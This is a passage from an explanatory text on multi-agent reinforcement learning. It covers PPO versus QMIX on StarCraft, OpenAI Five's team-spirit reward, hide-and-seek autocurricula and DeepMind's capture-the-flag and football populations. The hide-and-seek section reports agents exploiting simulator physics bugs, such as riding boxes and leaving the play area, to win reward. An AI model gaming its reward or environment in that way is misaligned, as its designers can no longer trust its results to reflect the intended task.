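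Suppose a marine at the back steps left just as a teammate kills an enemy. If the marine's value function did not predict the kill, PPO credits the step left for it, even though the step did not contribute. In other games the marine steps right at such a moment, and over enough games the two errors cancel out. Independent PPO relies on this averaging instead of credit assignment.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu et al., 2021) tested independent PPO alongside multi-agent PPO (MAPPO). MAPPO uses a central critic, as COMA does, so its value function also receives information about the whole battle during training.

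### Win rates against QMIX

Yu and colleagues compared both methods with QMIX on 23 maps and searched equally widely for good settings for each method. Training ran until results stopped improving or the agents had played 10 million steps. On 12 maps, all three methods won at least 95 per cent of test games. The table gives the median win rates, in per cent, over six training runs on the other 11.

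| Team | Enemy | MAPPO | Independent PPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | 100 | 98 | 92 |
| 5 marines | 6 marines | 89 | 88 | 76 |
| 8 marines | 9 marines | 97 | 97 | 92 |
| 10 marines | 11 marines | 97 | 93 | 95 |
| 25 marines | 25 marines | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| 27 marines | 30 marines | 94 | 70 | 39 |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 97 | 97 | 88 |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 84 | 83 | 83 |
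| Mixed infantry (MMM2) | a larger mixed force | 91 | 87 | 88 |
| 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | 88 | 84 | 9 |
| 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | 100 | 98 | 84 |

MAPPO did at least as well as QMIX on every map. Independent PPO came close to MAPPO on every map except the one with 27 marines, where MAPPO's extra information raised the win rate by 24 points. These comparisons use medians, though, and some individual runs went badly. In the battle against three Stalkers and six Zealots, MAPPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 34 points across the six runs.

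Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had concluded that a central value function made PPO worse. On the map with 24 Zerglings, their independent agents won 80 per cent of games, while an earlier version of MAPPO from another group won none. Yu and colleagues measured a median win rate of 100 per cent for MAPPO on the same map. The difference may be due to the value function's input. Joining all the agents' observations into one long input worked badly, especially with many agents. The game's summary of the battle worked better, but it leaves out details such as which actions an agent has available. Adding the agent's own observation to that summary gave strong results.

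A dead unit still receives the team reward, so its value function has to predict rewards that the unit can no longer affect. Yu and colleagues got clearly better results when they blanked out everything in a dead unit's input except its identity.

### Why an undivided reward was enough

Parameter sharing made a large difference on the hard maps. When Yu and colleagues gave each MAPPO agent its own networks, the win rate fell from 91 to 13 per cent on MMM2 and from 88 to 11 per cent with the six Hydralisks. On two of the easier maps, it fell only from 100 to 99 per cent.

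The earlier warehouse example suggests one reason. A robot among 100 needed about 100 times as many trials to learn from the average reward as from its own. If all 100 robots run on one network and face similar choices, each trial gives that network 100 samples instead of one, which roughly makes up for the extra noise. Despite its name, independent PPO also uses one network for all the agents.

Large batches also help with the averaging. Yu and colleagues found that results were poor below a certain batch size, and that going far above it could waste experience. Splitting each batch into four smaller updates made MAPPO fail on all the maps selected for that test. Reusing each batch for 15 passes gave poor results on MMM2 and on the map with 24 Zerglings, while 5 or 10 passes worked well.

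In experiments by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, independent PPO without clipping did poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate did not have the same effect as clipping. Both groups suggest that clipping helps by limiting how much teammates' policies change in each update, which keeps each agent's environment more stable.

There is less evidence for two other likely reasons, dense rewards and small teams. StarCraft agents earn reward whenever they damage an enemy, so reward quickly follows a good shot. Yu and colleagues also used dense rewards in six football exercises, where each player received the sum of all the players' rewards. MAPPO succeeded in 66 to 95 per cent of attempts there and QMIX in 3 to 16 per cent. But neither group tested the same StarCraft map with sparser rewards. SMAC's teams have at most 27 agents, and independent PPO won least often with the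 largest team. That fits the idea that averaging gets harder as teams grow, although QMIX did worst with a team of only six.

StarCraft may also lack the kind of coordination problem that VDN and QMIX failed to solve in the 3×3 game. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues confirmed that independent PPO can fail in a stag hunt with a penalty for hunting alone. They suggest that SMAC avoids this problem because its battles unfold over many steps, which breaks a difficult simultaneous choice into easier ones. For example, one marine can start shooting at an enemy and the others can join a moment later.

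### Winning without looking

High win rates on SMAC do not necessarily mean that agents respond to each other. Ellis and colleagues trained versions of MAPPO and QMIX whose policies received only the time step and the agent's identity, so they could not react to anything that happened in the battle. On several maps, including the even fight with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, MAPPO did as well without observations as with them. With 8 marines against 9, or 27 against 30, the policies without observations did worse but still won often. On four maps, neither algorithm learned a good policy without observations: 5 marines against 6, the Hydralisks, the 24 Zerglings, and the Stalkers and Zealots facing one extra Zealot.

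Blind policies can work because every battle on a given map starts with the same units in the same positions, and there is little randomness afterwards. For most of a battle, Ellis and colleagues could also use the time step alone to predict QMIX's learned team values with an error of 5 to 10 per cent.

These findings don't fully explain PPO's advantage over QMIX, because three of MAPPO's five largest leads in the table, including the 79-point lead with the Hydralisks, are on maps where blind policies failed. But on many other maps, a team could win by repeating a memorised sequence of actions. The foraging robots that always started from the same layout had the same limitation.

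SMACv2, the harder version, draws new unit types and starting positions for every battle and changes the units' sight and attack ranges. In an additional challenge, only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it, so teammates have to infer the enemy's position from that agent's behaviour. In the original version, units usually saw much the same things. Blind policies failed on SMACv2, and Ellis and colleagues report that several of the best algorithms of the time struggled with many of its battles.

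### Help that nobody sees

A StarCraft agent that shoots an enemy gets a reward almost at once. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), Malenfant and Richards studied a task in which an agent's most helpful action earns nothing until much later, and the agent that benefits does not know that anyone helped. They named the task after Manitokan, a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains in which people left goods for others at effigies.

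Two agents move around a 4-by-4 grid for up to 150 steps, and each sees only the nine squares around it. Each agent has a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both agents earn another 1 when both doors are open. The first agent to use the key therefore has to drop it for the other.

The first agent loses nothing by dropping the key, because it no longer needs the key. The agents' interests do not conflict at that point, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. But the drop earns a reward only if the other agent finds the key and has learned what to do with it. An agent that finds the key also can't tell whether its partner left it there or nobody has touched it yet.

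Malenfant and Richards trained agents with nine algorithms: VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, COMA, MAPPO, independent PPO, plain policy gradients with a value function, MAVEN (which adds exploration), and SAF (which adds learned communication). After training, the agents from all nine opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. With VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN, the agents stopped dropping the key and were also bad at opening their own doors. MAPPO agents learned to open their own doors but then almost never gave up the key.

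The agents did no better when told whether their door was open and whether they held the key. Knowing their own last action helped, but only when they were trained with plain policy gradients. Those agents had a memory, so they could now connect a reward with having dropped the key earlier. They opened both doors much more often than random agents, while COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed. When Malenfant and Richards gave the policy-gradient agents their last eight actions in scrambled order, their success rate fell almost to zero.

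Even the successful agents cooperated unreliably. Malenfant and Richards explain this by splitting an agent's expected return into two parts, J = J_d + J_c, where J_d comes from the individual reward and J_c from the collective reward. Once an agent has opened its door, J_c depends on the actions of its partner, which is still learning. They therefore added a correction to the training update to estimate how J_c changes as the partner's policy changes. The correction uses the second derivative ∇ᵢ∇ⱼJ_c, taken with respect to both agents' parameters.

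A simpler version, called self-correction, uses the agent's own policy in place of its partner's, on the grounds that both agents receive the same collective reward and have the same best policy. Self-correction needs no access to the partner, but the designer must be able to separate the collective reward from the individual one. In longer training runs, policy-gradient agents reached a fairly high success rate with or without a correction, but success varied least with self-correction. LOLA, an older method that uses the partner's policy, was less stable. Knowing the last action therefore made cooperation possible, and the correction made it more reliable.

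The reason PPO failed is less clear. Malenfant and Richards suggest that clipping, which was useful in StarCraft, may cause problems when the reward depends on a partner whose behaviour keeps changing. But they trained their MAPPO and independent PPO agents with 15 passes over each batch and ε set to 0.2. Yu and colleagues recommend at most 10 passes and a smaller ε for difficult tasks, so PPO might do better with other settings.

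When Malenfant and Richards removed the agents' reward for opening their own doors and kept only the collective reward, the policy-gradient agents succeeded much less often. With only the individual reward, they never opened both doors. A bonus for dropping the key after using it sped up learning, but a penalty for holding on to it made agents avoid the key altogether.

### One network, 900 separate rewards

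The StarCraft agents shared both a reward and a network. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, January 2026) studied 900 agents that shared only a network. The agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours on a grid. One network chose all their moves and learned from all their experience, but each agent's reward was its own average payoff from its four games.

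Two cooperators each get 1 and two defectors each get 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 + D and the cooperator gets −D. An agent therefore gains D in a single round by defecting, whatever its neighbours do. If it cooperates instead, it loses D but its neighbours gain 1 + D between them, so the group's total rises by 1.

With a team reward, every agent would do better by cooperating. With a partly shared reward, this would be true only if the reward were almost fully shared, because averaging spreads that gain of 1 across 900 agents. At D = 0.25, an agent does better by cooperating in a single round only if τ/900 > 0.25(1 − τ), so the reward-mixing weight τ must be above about 0.996.

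Weng and Lee found that agents often cooperated when they explored little during training, even though defecting brought a higher reward in any single round. As exploration or D increased, cooperation declined and the network's estimates for cooperating and defecting moved closer together. Each agent saw only its own last move and those of its neighbours. When Weng and Lee also gave the network the current exploration level and the progress of training, cooperation stayed stable as exploration increased. Either signal alone helped only at some exploration levels.

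Weng and Lee blame the decline on all the agents sharing one network. To test this, they split the agents randomly into ten groups, each with its own network, and cooperation partly recovered at high levels of exploration. But the grouped agents cooperated so much less overall that Weng and Lee had to define collapse as cooperation below 15 per cent for the groups, compared with 55 per cent for the single network. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that less sharing is better.

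These agents had identical weights but learned to defect against each other. Like the earlier example of a chess program that plays itself, this shows that identical weights do not give agents a common goal. Because each agent earned an individual reward, the experiment does not show that exploration breaks up a team with a common reward.

### When learning joint actions helps

Another way to connect agents is to have them learn the value of their combined actions. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two predators chasing two prey on a grid. The agents were "embodied" in that they had limits on speed and, in some settings, stamina. Independent learners learned from their own rewards. Central learners kept one table of values for each team's 25 joint actions and learned from the team's total reward.

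After 200,000 training episodes, the central learners generally did worse as both predators and prey, on 5-by-5 and 8-by-8 grids. To separate the effects of the reward and the table, Atif and colleagues also trained independent learners on the team's total reward. On the small grid with equal speeds, sharing the reward made captures take 3.3 steps longer, and the joint table added another 4.3 steps. On the large grid, sharing the reward made captures 4.9 to 10.9 steps faster in five of six settings. However, the prey also learned from a shared reward in those runs, so captures may have been faster only because the prey had become easier to catch.

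The central learners had a joint table, but each agent chose its move by averaging over its partner's possible moves. When both predators instead took the best joint action in the table, they caught fast prey on the small grid in 23.7 steps rather than 40.8. This large gain appeared only with unlimited stamina.

On the large grid, the same change made predators 6 to 15 per cent slower, probably because they lacked experience. All values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so actions the predators had never tried looked best. In 80 to 94 per cent of the situations they faced there, they had never tried the joint action with the highest value in their table.

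One predator could catch a prey alone, so the task did not require teamwork, and the predators learned little of it. On the small grid they often reached a prey together, but mostly from the same side, and hunting as a pair rarely gave them an advantage. Some apparent differences between the methods came from how the code chose between equally valued actions. Changing this for independent learners on the large grid reversed which method made captures faster in four of the six settings.

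## Dota 2 and hide-and-seek: team reward in competition

The StarCraft teams fought the game's built-in AI, which never improved. A team can instead train by *self-play*, against current and earlier copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. In 2019 OpenAI published two large self-play experiments, one with teams of five playing the video game Dota 2 and the other with teams of up to three playing hide-and-seek.

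### Five copies of one network

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, who collects gold and experience to grow stronger. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each of OpenAI's agents made about 20,000 decisions per game.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the training of OpenAI Five, a network of about 159 million parameters, to play all five heroes on a team. A separate copy of the network controlled each hero, with its own memory and an extra input identifying the hero. Dota teammates share whatever any of them can see, so the five copies received nearly the same observations. The engineers used fixed rules for some decisions, such as which items to buy, and restricted the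 game to 17 of its 117 heroes.

The heroes could not send each other messages. Irpan (2018), commenting on the first version, had expected the task to need some communication, such as each network seeing what the others had just done. The final version did pool part of the processed observations from the five copies of the network, so each copy could use the few inputs that only a teammate received.

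OpenAI trained the network with PPO, the method that performed well in StarCraft. The current version played itself in 80 per cent of games and older versions in the rest, so that it would not forget how to beat earlier strategies.

### What the heroes earned

Each hero received 5 for a win, but a single reward after 20,000 decisions is hard to learn from. The designers therefore added rewards for things good players generally try to do. A hero earned 0.006 for each unit of gold and lost 1 for dying. When the team destroyed one of the enemy's outermost towers, all five heroes received 2.25.

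OpenAI also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward. Without this step, both teams could have done well by peacefully collecting gold. The subtraction was meant to stop the agents from finding such "positive-sum situations" (OpenAI, 2018).

OpenAI called the reward-mixing weight τ *team spirit*. If one hero collects 100 gold, worth a reward of 0.6, then at τ = 0.3 that hero keeps 0.456 and each teammate receives 0.036. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.12. Berner and colleagues wanted to end at τ = 1 because only the team's success ultimately matters, but they started with a low τ so that each hero got a clearer reward signal while it learned to fight.

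Raising τ changes which actions pay. Suppose a hero can die to save two teammates who would otherwise both die. Ignoring all other rewards, the sacrifice changes that hero's training reward by

−(1 − τ) + τ × (2 − 1)/5 = −1 + 1.2τ

which is positive only when τ is above 0.83.

Even at τ = 0, the heroes had some shared incentives, since all five always received the full reward for towers and wins. Team spirit affected only the individual rewards, such as those for gold and survival. Raising it could still encourage joint attacks, because a hero who gives up 100 gold to help attack a tower loses 0.6 in reward at τ = 0 but only 0.12 at τ = 1, while the reward for the tower stays at 2.25.

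### The schedule and its evidence

Over ten months, OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.0. It then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the code. Rerun's team spirit stayed at 0.3 for 13 days and then rose to 0.8 over a day or two. Berner and colleagues had planned to raise it to 1.0, but they stopped training because Rerun was already winning over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun therefore didn't need full reward sharing to reach that level, though full sharing might have improved it further.

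The only direct test of team spirit covered early training. Berner and colleagues ran smaller experiments, each about a week long, with different values of τ. On TrueSkill, the scale they used to measure skill, a randomly moving agent scores 0, a simple scripted bot about 105, and the version that beat the world champions 254. Agents with τ = 0 learned fastest up to a score of 125, but agents with τ = 0.5 were ahead by 150 and 175. Berner and colleagues suggest that τ = 1 would be best later in training, but the experiments ended well before professional level, and training was too expensive to repeat every run.

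Team spirit may also have affected how well the agents coped with an item called Divine Rapier, which falls to the ground when its owner dies and which anyone can then pick up. When Rerun's heroes could buy it, their play got worse. The original agent had no such trouble. Berner and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this was because they introduced the item only after team spirit had reached 1. The explanation is plausible because under full sharing it doesn't matter which teammate holds a valuable item, which removes one source of noise in the individual rewards.

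### Against professionals and the public

Berner and colleagues list these matches against strong human teams.

| Date | Opponents | Games won by OpenAI Five | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 | 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming and Chinese Legends | 0 | 2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
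| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

The loss on 5 August came after the audience deliberately chose a bad set of heroes for OpenAI Five. The two losses later that month were at The International, the game's world championship. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the system kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games.

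From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against the system, which won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, often because they were losing. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent. Only 29 teams beat it. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off learning, so players could repeat whatever had worked, and that two teams had winning streaks of three to ten games. A system can therefore win nearly every game and still have weaknesses that a few teams can exploit repeatedly.

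After a match in June 2018, the commentator Blitz compared the system's teamwork to that of "five selfless players". The system repeatedly gave up the safer side of its own territory to take control of the enemy's safer side, a tactic that professionals had adopted only a few years earlier.

Berner and colleagues also looked for joint plans inside the network. They trained small additional networks to predict, from each hero's memory, whether that hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In several attacks during the first game against OG, all five predictions rose and all five heroes took part. In one failed attack, the predictions for two heroes rose as they approached a tower and fell when the opponents chased them away. The network's memory evidently held information about what each hero was about to do. That information would look much the same whether the heroes were following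 a shared plan or each had learned what usually happens next.

### Human teammates

At the match against OG, OpenAI showed games in which people played alongside copies of the network. The network had trained only alongside copies of itself, and OpenAI wrote afterward that it had expected games with people to require dedicated training. Testers said they felt supported. The commentator Sheever said of one teammate, "my Viper gave his life for me at some point". Later that month, 18,689 people tried the cooperative mode, according to WIN.gg.

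A sacrifice like the Viper's is consistent with a fully shared reward, under which a hero's death lowers each teammate's reward as much as its own. But OpenAI Five attacked with badly wounded heroes more readily than people do, so the Viper may have taken a risk that went wrong. OpenAI's account relies on impressions like Sheever's and does not compare mixed teams with all-human ones. The games show that the network could cope with teammates that behaved differently from its own copies, which many jointly trained agents cannot do.

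### How much credit team spirit deserves

The OpenAI Five experiments support only the claim that a moderate amount of reward sharing sped up part of early training. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) goes further and describes team spirit as central to OpenAI Five's approach. Berner and colleagues did not train a full-scale agent with team spirit fixed at 0, so their results don't show how much of the final teamwork would have appeared without reward sharing.

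The agents would probably have learned some teamwork without a schedule for team spirit. In another small experiment, Berner and colleagues removed every reward except the one for winning or losing. All five heroes then received the same reward, so the value of τ, which controls averaging across the team, made no difference. These agents learned much more slowly but reached a TrueSkill of 155, far above the scripted bot, so the extra rewards mainly saved time. The agents played the opening less well, but Berner and colleagues judged from watching the games that they had learned to coordinate fights late in the game.

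They also distorted play for a while. At one stage, the heroes habitually moved around as a group of five and fought whoever they met, which earned more in the short term but left gold elsewhere on the map uncollected. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to different areas during training and penalising them for leaving. A later test showed that this had made little difference.

OpenAI attributed the improvement between the losses of August 2018 and the victory over OG to eight times more training compute. Scale was clearly important, but the engineers also changed the network. Three days after the second loss at The International, they more than tripled its number of parameters, and over the following months they gave it control of more actions. Rerun then surpassed the final agent with about a fifth of the compute, because it trained on the finished design from the start.

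Scale also made a shared reward more practical. Under the assumptions of the earlier warehouse example, a team of five needs about five times as many trials to learn from an average reward as from individual ones. That is a modest increase for a system that learned from up to three million time steps in each batch. Every version used both self-play and parameter sharing, so their separate contributions are unknown.

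### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) used a much simpler reward. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward. A hidden agent therefore still lost points when a seeker could see a teammate.

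Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and no agent earned any reward. The agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp. The only other part of the reward was a penalty of 10 for straying too far from the play area.

As training went on, each side learned to counter the other's strategies. Researchers call this sequence an *autocurriculum* because the competitors set each other new problems that no designer planned. The table gives the approximate number of games the agents had played when each strategy appeared.

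| Strategy | Team | Games played (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building a fort from locked boxes | Hiders | 25 |
| Using a ramp to climb into the fort | Seekers | 100 |
| Moving the ramps far away and locking them | Hiders | 110 |
| Riding a box to the fort | Seekers | 380 |
| Locking every box before building | Hiders | 458 |

The last figure comes from a news article, *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019). The others come from Baker and colleagues, who had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away.

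The agents trained with PPO and shared one network. Agents with separate networks also reached all six stages, but they needed more experience. As in MAPPO, the value function received information about the whole game during training. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what each agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of compute did not get beyond using ramps.

### What the teams added

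Most of this sequence did not need teams. When Baker and colleagues trained one hider against one seeker in the same randomised settings, all six strategies still appeared, so competition was enough to produce the forts and the ways of breaking into them.

Teams did make a difference when there were no walls to build against. Lone hiders learned only to run away and use boxes as moving shields, while hiders trained in games with one to three agents on each side got as far as locking the ramps away. Extra teammates may have helped because a fort in the open takes more boxes. But varying the team size also made the games more diverse, and Baker and colleagues found that diversity itself encouraged new strategies.

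Hiders in a team divided the work, often each fetching a different box when they built a shelter. Once they had learned to lock all the boxes first, teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. These gains may have been small partly because there were only so many boxes to lock. In a simpler layout with a single room to defend, one hider dragged a ramp inside while the other passed it a box to block the door.

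The hiders worked together most closely in a variant where they had to protect food. Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it, but two hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation time. The third followed at a distance, waited until the other two were out of the way, and brought a box to help wall the seekers in. The team reward had no terms for any of these roles.

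### Exploiting the simulator

Seekers could ride boxes because the designers had programmed movement in a way that let agents push themselves along even when off the ground. A seeker that climbed onto a box and grabbed it could therefore move the box from on top. The researchers had not foreseen this, Quanta Magazine reported. Some hiders left the play area, shielding themselves with boxes, and other agents exploited small errors in the simulated physics.

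Agents earned the same reward whether they won by building a good fort or by exploiting a programming oversight. Each agent also benefited when a teammate found a trick that worked, so the team reward did nothing to discourage such tricks. Surfing was clever in this simulator, but a team that relied on it would fail in one with more realistic boxes.

Baker and colleagues tested how well the agents' skills transferred to five new tasks in the same simulator. After additional training on each task, agents from hide-and-seek did slightly better on three of them than agents starting from scratch. But they learned slightly more slowly when the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, even though they had built forts in hide-and-seek. All five tasks involved a single agent, so the tasks did not test whether cooperation transferred. In a separate test, still in hide-and-seek, the hiders coped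 fairly well in teams of four to six, which were larger than any they had trained in.

### Cooperation that stops at the team

OpenAI wrote that it was hopeful future AI could be very beneficial because a competitive system was so easy to turn into a cooperative one. The mixed games only weakly support that hope, because people replaced some of the teammates but the aim was still to beat the other team.

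During self-play in Dota 2, the same network controlled both sides. One of its inputs indicated whether each unit was on its own team, and the network used this to decide whether to protect a hero or try to kill it. In both Dota 2 and hide-and-seek, the designers also set the rewards so that one side's gain was the other's loss, so training never favoured an outcome that was better for everyone. A hider that learned to pass a box to its teammate also learned, in the food game, to help wall in its opponents.

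## Capture the flag and football: populations that evolve their rewards

OpenAI's engineers chose by hand how much reward a Dota hero received for gold or a tower, and they also set the schedule for team spirit. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers at DeepMind automated part of this work with a search procedure. They trained populations of agents that each learned from different rewards, and the procedure copied the reward settings of agents whose teams won to other agents.

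### Copying the winners

A learning algorithm has settings, called hyperparameters, such as the size of each learning step. Designers usually fix them before training, although the best values may change as the agent improves. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) proposed adjusting them during training by replacing weaker networks with copies of stronger ones and slightly changing the copies' settings. In *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019) used a version of this method outside games, to train a network that produces human speech.

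In a team game, the members of the population also serve as each other's teammates and opponents. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in this way:

1. Each agent starts with its own network and with randomly chosen rewards and settings.
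2. For each game, the matchmaking picks one agent at random and three others, preferring agents of similar skill. It then splits the four into two teams at random.
3. Each agent adjusts its network by reinforcement learning, using only its own experience.
4. The results update the agents' Elo ratings, a measure of skill that comes from chess.
5. Periodically, the procedure compares each agent with another member of the population. If the ratings favour the other agent by enough, the weaker one takes over its network, rewards and settings.
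6. Most of the copied rewards and settings have a 5 per cent chance each of changing by 20 per cent, up or down. The agent then plays 1,000 games before it can change again.

The matchmaking is about 18 times as likely to pick an agent of equal skill as one that would lose nine games in ten, so most games are close enough for the result to be informative.

Shuffling the teams also assigns credit to individual agents, though slowly. A team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. If three agents are rated 1,000 and a lazy agent is rated 800, any team with the lazy agent is 200 points behind and should win about 24 per cent of its games. A lazy agent may benefit from a good teammate in one game, but its rating falls over many games with different teammates.

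Like VDN, the sum can't represent two agents being worth more or less together than they are separately. When the procedure compares two agents, it predicts the result of two copies of one against two copies of the other. A specialist defender could get a high rating by playing alongside good attackers, even though a team of two such defenders might never score.

### An inner and an outer loop

The game was a version of capture the flag from the video game Quake III Arena. Each team of two has a base with a flag. A player scores by picking up the other team's flag and carrying it home, if their own team's flag is still there. Players can tag an opponent, who drops any flag they are carrying and restarts from their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent saw only the pixels of its own first-person view and could not send messages. The maps varied from game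 to game, so agents could not memorise a route the way the blind StarCraft policies memorised a sequence of moves.

An agent makes 4,500 decisions in a game that has only one result. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents by self-play with a reward only for winning or losing, the agents learned nothing. They therefore gave each agent an *internal reward*, with a separate weight for each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. If eₜ is what happens at step t and w gives the weight of each event, the two loops are:

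- Inner loop: the agent adjusts its policy to increase the expected value of w(e₀) + γw(e₁) + γ²w(e₂) + …
- Outer loop: selection adjusts w to increase the probability that the agent's team wins.

Suppose one agent's reward weights make a tag worth ten times as much as a capture. In the inner loop, it learns to chase opponents and collects a lot of internal reward. But its teams lose, so its rating falls and it eventually copies an agent with different weights. The finished agents, called FTW ("for the win"), never received a reward directly for winning. The same kind of search can evolve altruism in social dilemmas such as Cleanup.

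The designers still picked the 13 events and decided which were good and which were bad. Mutation could only multiply a weight, so a reward could grow or shrink but never turn into a penalty. Three of the events were a teammate capturing, picking up or returning a flag. The search therefore covered how much an agent gained from a teammate's capture compared with its own, which is close to the reward-mixing weight τ. The game's standard points system gives 5 points for a teammate's capture and 6 for the agent's own.

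Early in training, the agents' rewards put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for an opponent's capture doubled. None of these three weights concerns a teammate, so these changes don't show whether selection made agents value a teammate's success more.

### What each part contributed

Jaderberg and colleagues trained simpler versions of the agent for comparison. In one test, two copies of an agent trained only on the full game played capture the flag without opponents and had to collect as many flags as they could. This test resembles the Fetch task for VDN. The table gives the average number of flags per match. From the third row on, each row changes or adds one part of the agent in the row above it.

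| Agent | Flags |
|---|---|
| The game's scripted bots | 14 |
| Self-play with the standard points as reward | 9 |
| Population instead of self-play | 14 |
| Evolved internal rewards instead of standard points | 23 |
| Two-speed memory (the full FTW agent) | 37 |

The two-speed memory has one part that updates at every step and another that updates every 5 to 20 steps, which helps the agent follow a plan for longer. It added 14 flags, more than the evolved rewards (9) or the population (5). The step from self-play to a population made two changes at once, giving the agents more varied partners and evolving their settings.

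The test only partly measures cooperation, because two fast runners who ignored each other would also collect many flags. But the agents ranked similarly in the full game. Agents rewarded with standard points levelled off below strong human players, while FTW agents far surpassed those players.

### Playing against people and alongside them

Forty people who had experience with first-person games took part in tournaments on maps that neither they nor the agents had seen. The organisers mixed people and agents at random, did not tell the players which were which, and did not let them communicate. A team of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two FTW agents. People beat a team of two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5 per cent probability of winning.

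Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that the agents can cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. The evidence is weak, because a strong agent might sometimes win despite a weaker partner. A better test would be whether mixed teams do better than their members' skill predicts. Capture the flag also requires partners to share few conventions, unlike the card game Hanabi, in which unfamiliar partners with different conventions can fail completely.

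Speed and aim explain part of the agents' advantage. The agents responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and 80 per cent of their tags hit, compared with 48 per cent for people. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people.

Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, then looked for weaknesses in the agents. They first played on a single complex map. After six hours they could win consistently, because they had mapped the agents' usual routes and planned their captures around them. When the map changed from game to game, the testers won only 25 per cent of games and drew 6.3 per cent. As in OpenAI's public Dota games, the agents had stopped learning, so they could not adapt to opponents who studied them.

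### Finding behaviours without naming them first

People who look for teamwork in a game will probably see some. To reduce this bias, Jaderberg and colleagues had an algorithm sort the behaviour before they interpreted it. They recorded 1,000 games for each type of agent, cut them into two-second clips, and noted 56 yes-or-no facts about each step, such as whether the teammate was in the same room and who held each flag. A network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a statistical model grouped similar clips into 32 clusters.

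Several clusters matched tactics that human players use, such as waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, following a teammate, and defending their own base. The sorting was automatic, but the researchers had chosen the 56 facts, so it could find only patterns that those facts describe.

The clusters also show how the agents' tactics changed during training. Following a teammate who carried the flag became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the base was most common near the end, when the penalty for an opponent's capture had grown. Overall, human play most resembled that of FTW agents after 200,000 games of training, less than halfway through.

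The researchers also looked inside the network and found a neuron that was active only when the teammate held the flag, although they had not explicitly trained the agent to represent this.

### From chasing the ball to passing

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) trained 32 agents to play two-a-side football in a physics simulator. Some of the rewards in capture the flag referred to teammates, but in this study only the reward for the result of the game did. Each player was a ball-shaped body with two fixed arms, and it kicked by spinning. The training procedure picked the four players for each match at random, regardless of skill.

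Players received a reward for a goal and a penalty for conceding one. They also received rewards when they moved towards the ball and when the ball moved towards the opponents' goal. These extra rewards made early learning easier, but the reward for moving towards the ball encourages both teammates to chase it.

Each of the four rewards had its own weight and discount factor, and evolution adjusted them all based on match results. The discount factor matters because the benefit of a pass comes later than that of a touch of the ball. Players chose an action every 0.05 seconds, so a reward loses half its value in about a third of a second with a discount factor of 0.9, and in about three and a half seconds with 0.99. During training, the discount factors for goals rose, so players learned to look further ahead. The reward for running to the ball became less important, and its discount factor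 fell. The penalty for conceding a goal shrank towards zero at first and later grew again, so players learned to attack before they learned to defend.

Several measures suggest that the players also began to work together:

- **Spacing.** The share of time that teammates spent at least five metres apart fell at first, as both chased the ball, and then rose.
- **Passing.** The total number of passes stayed flat, but passes over more than ten metres became much more common. By the end they were as frequent as interceptions over that distance.
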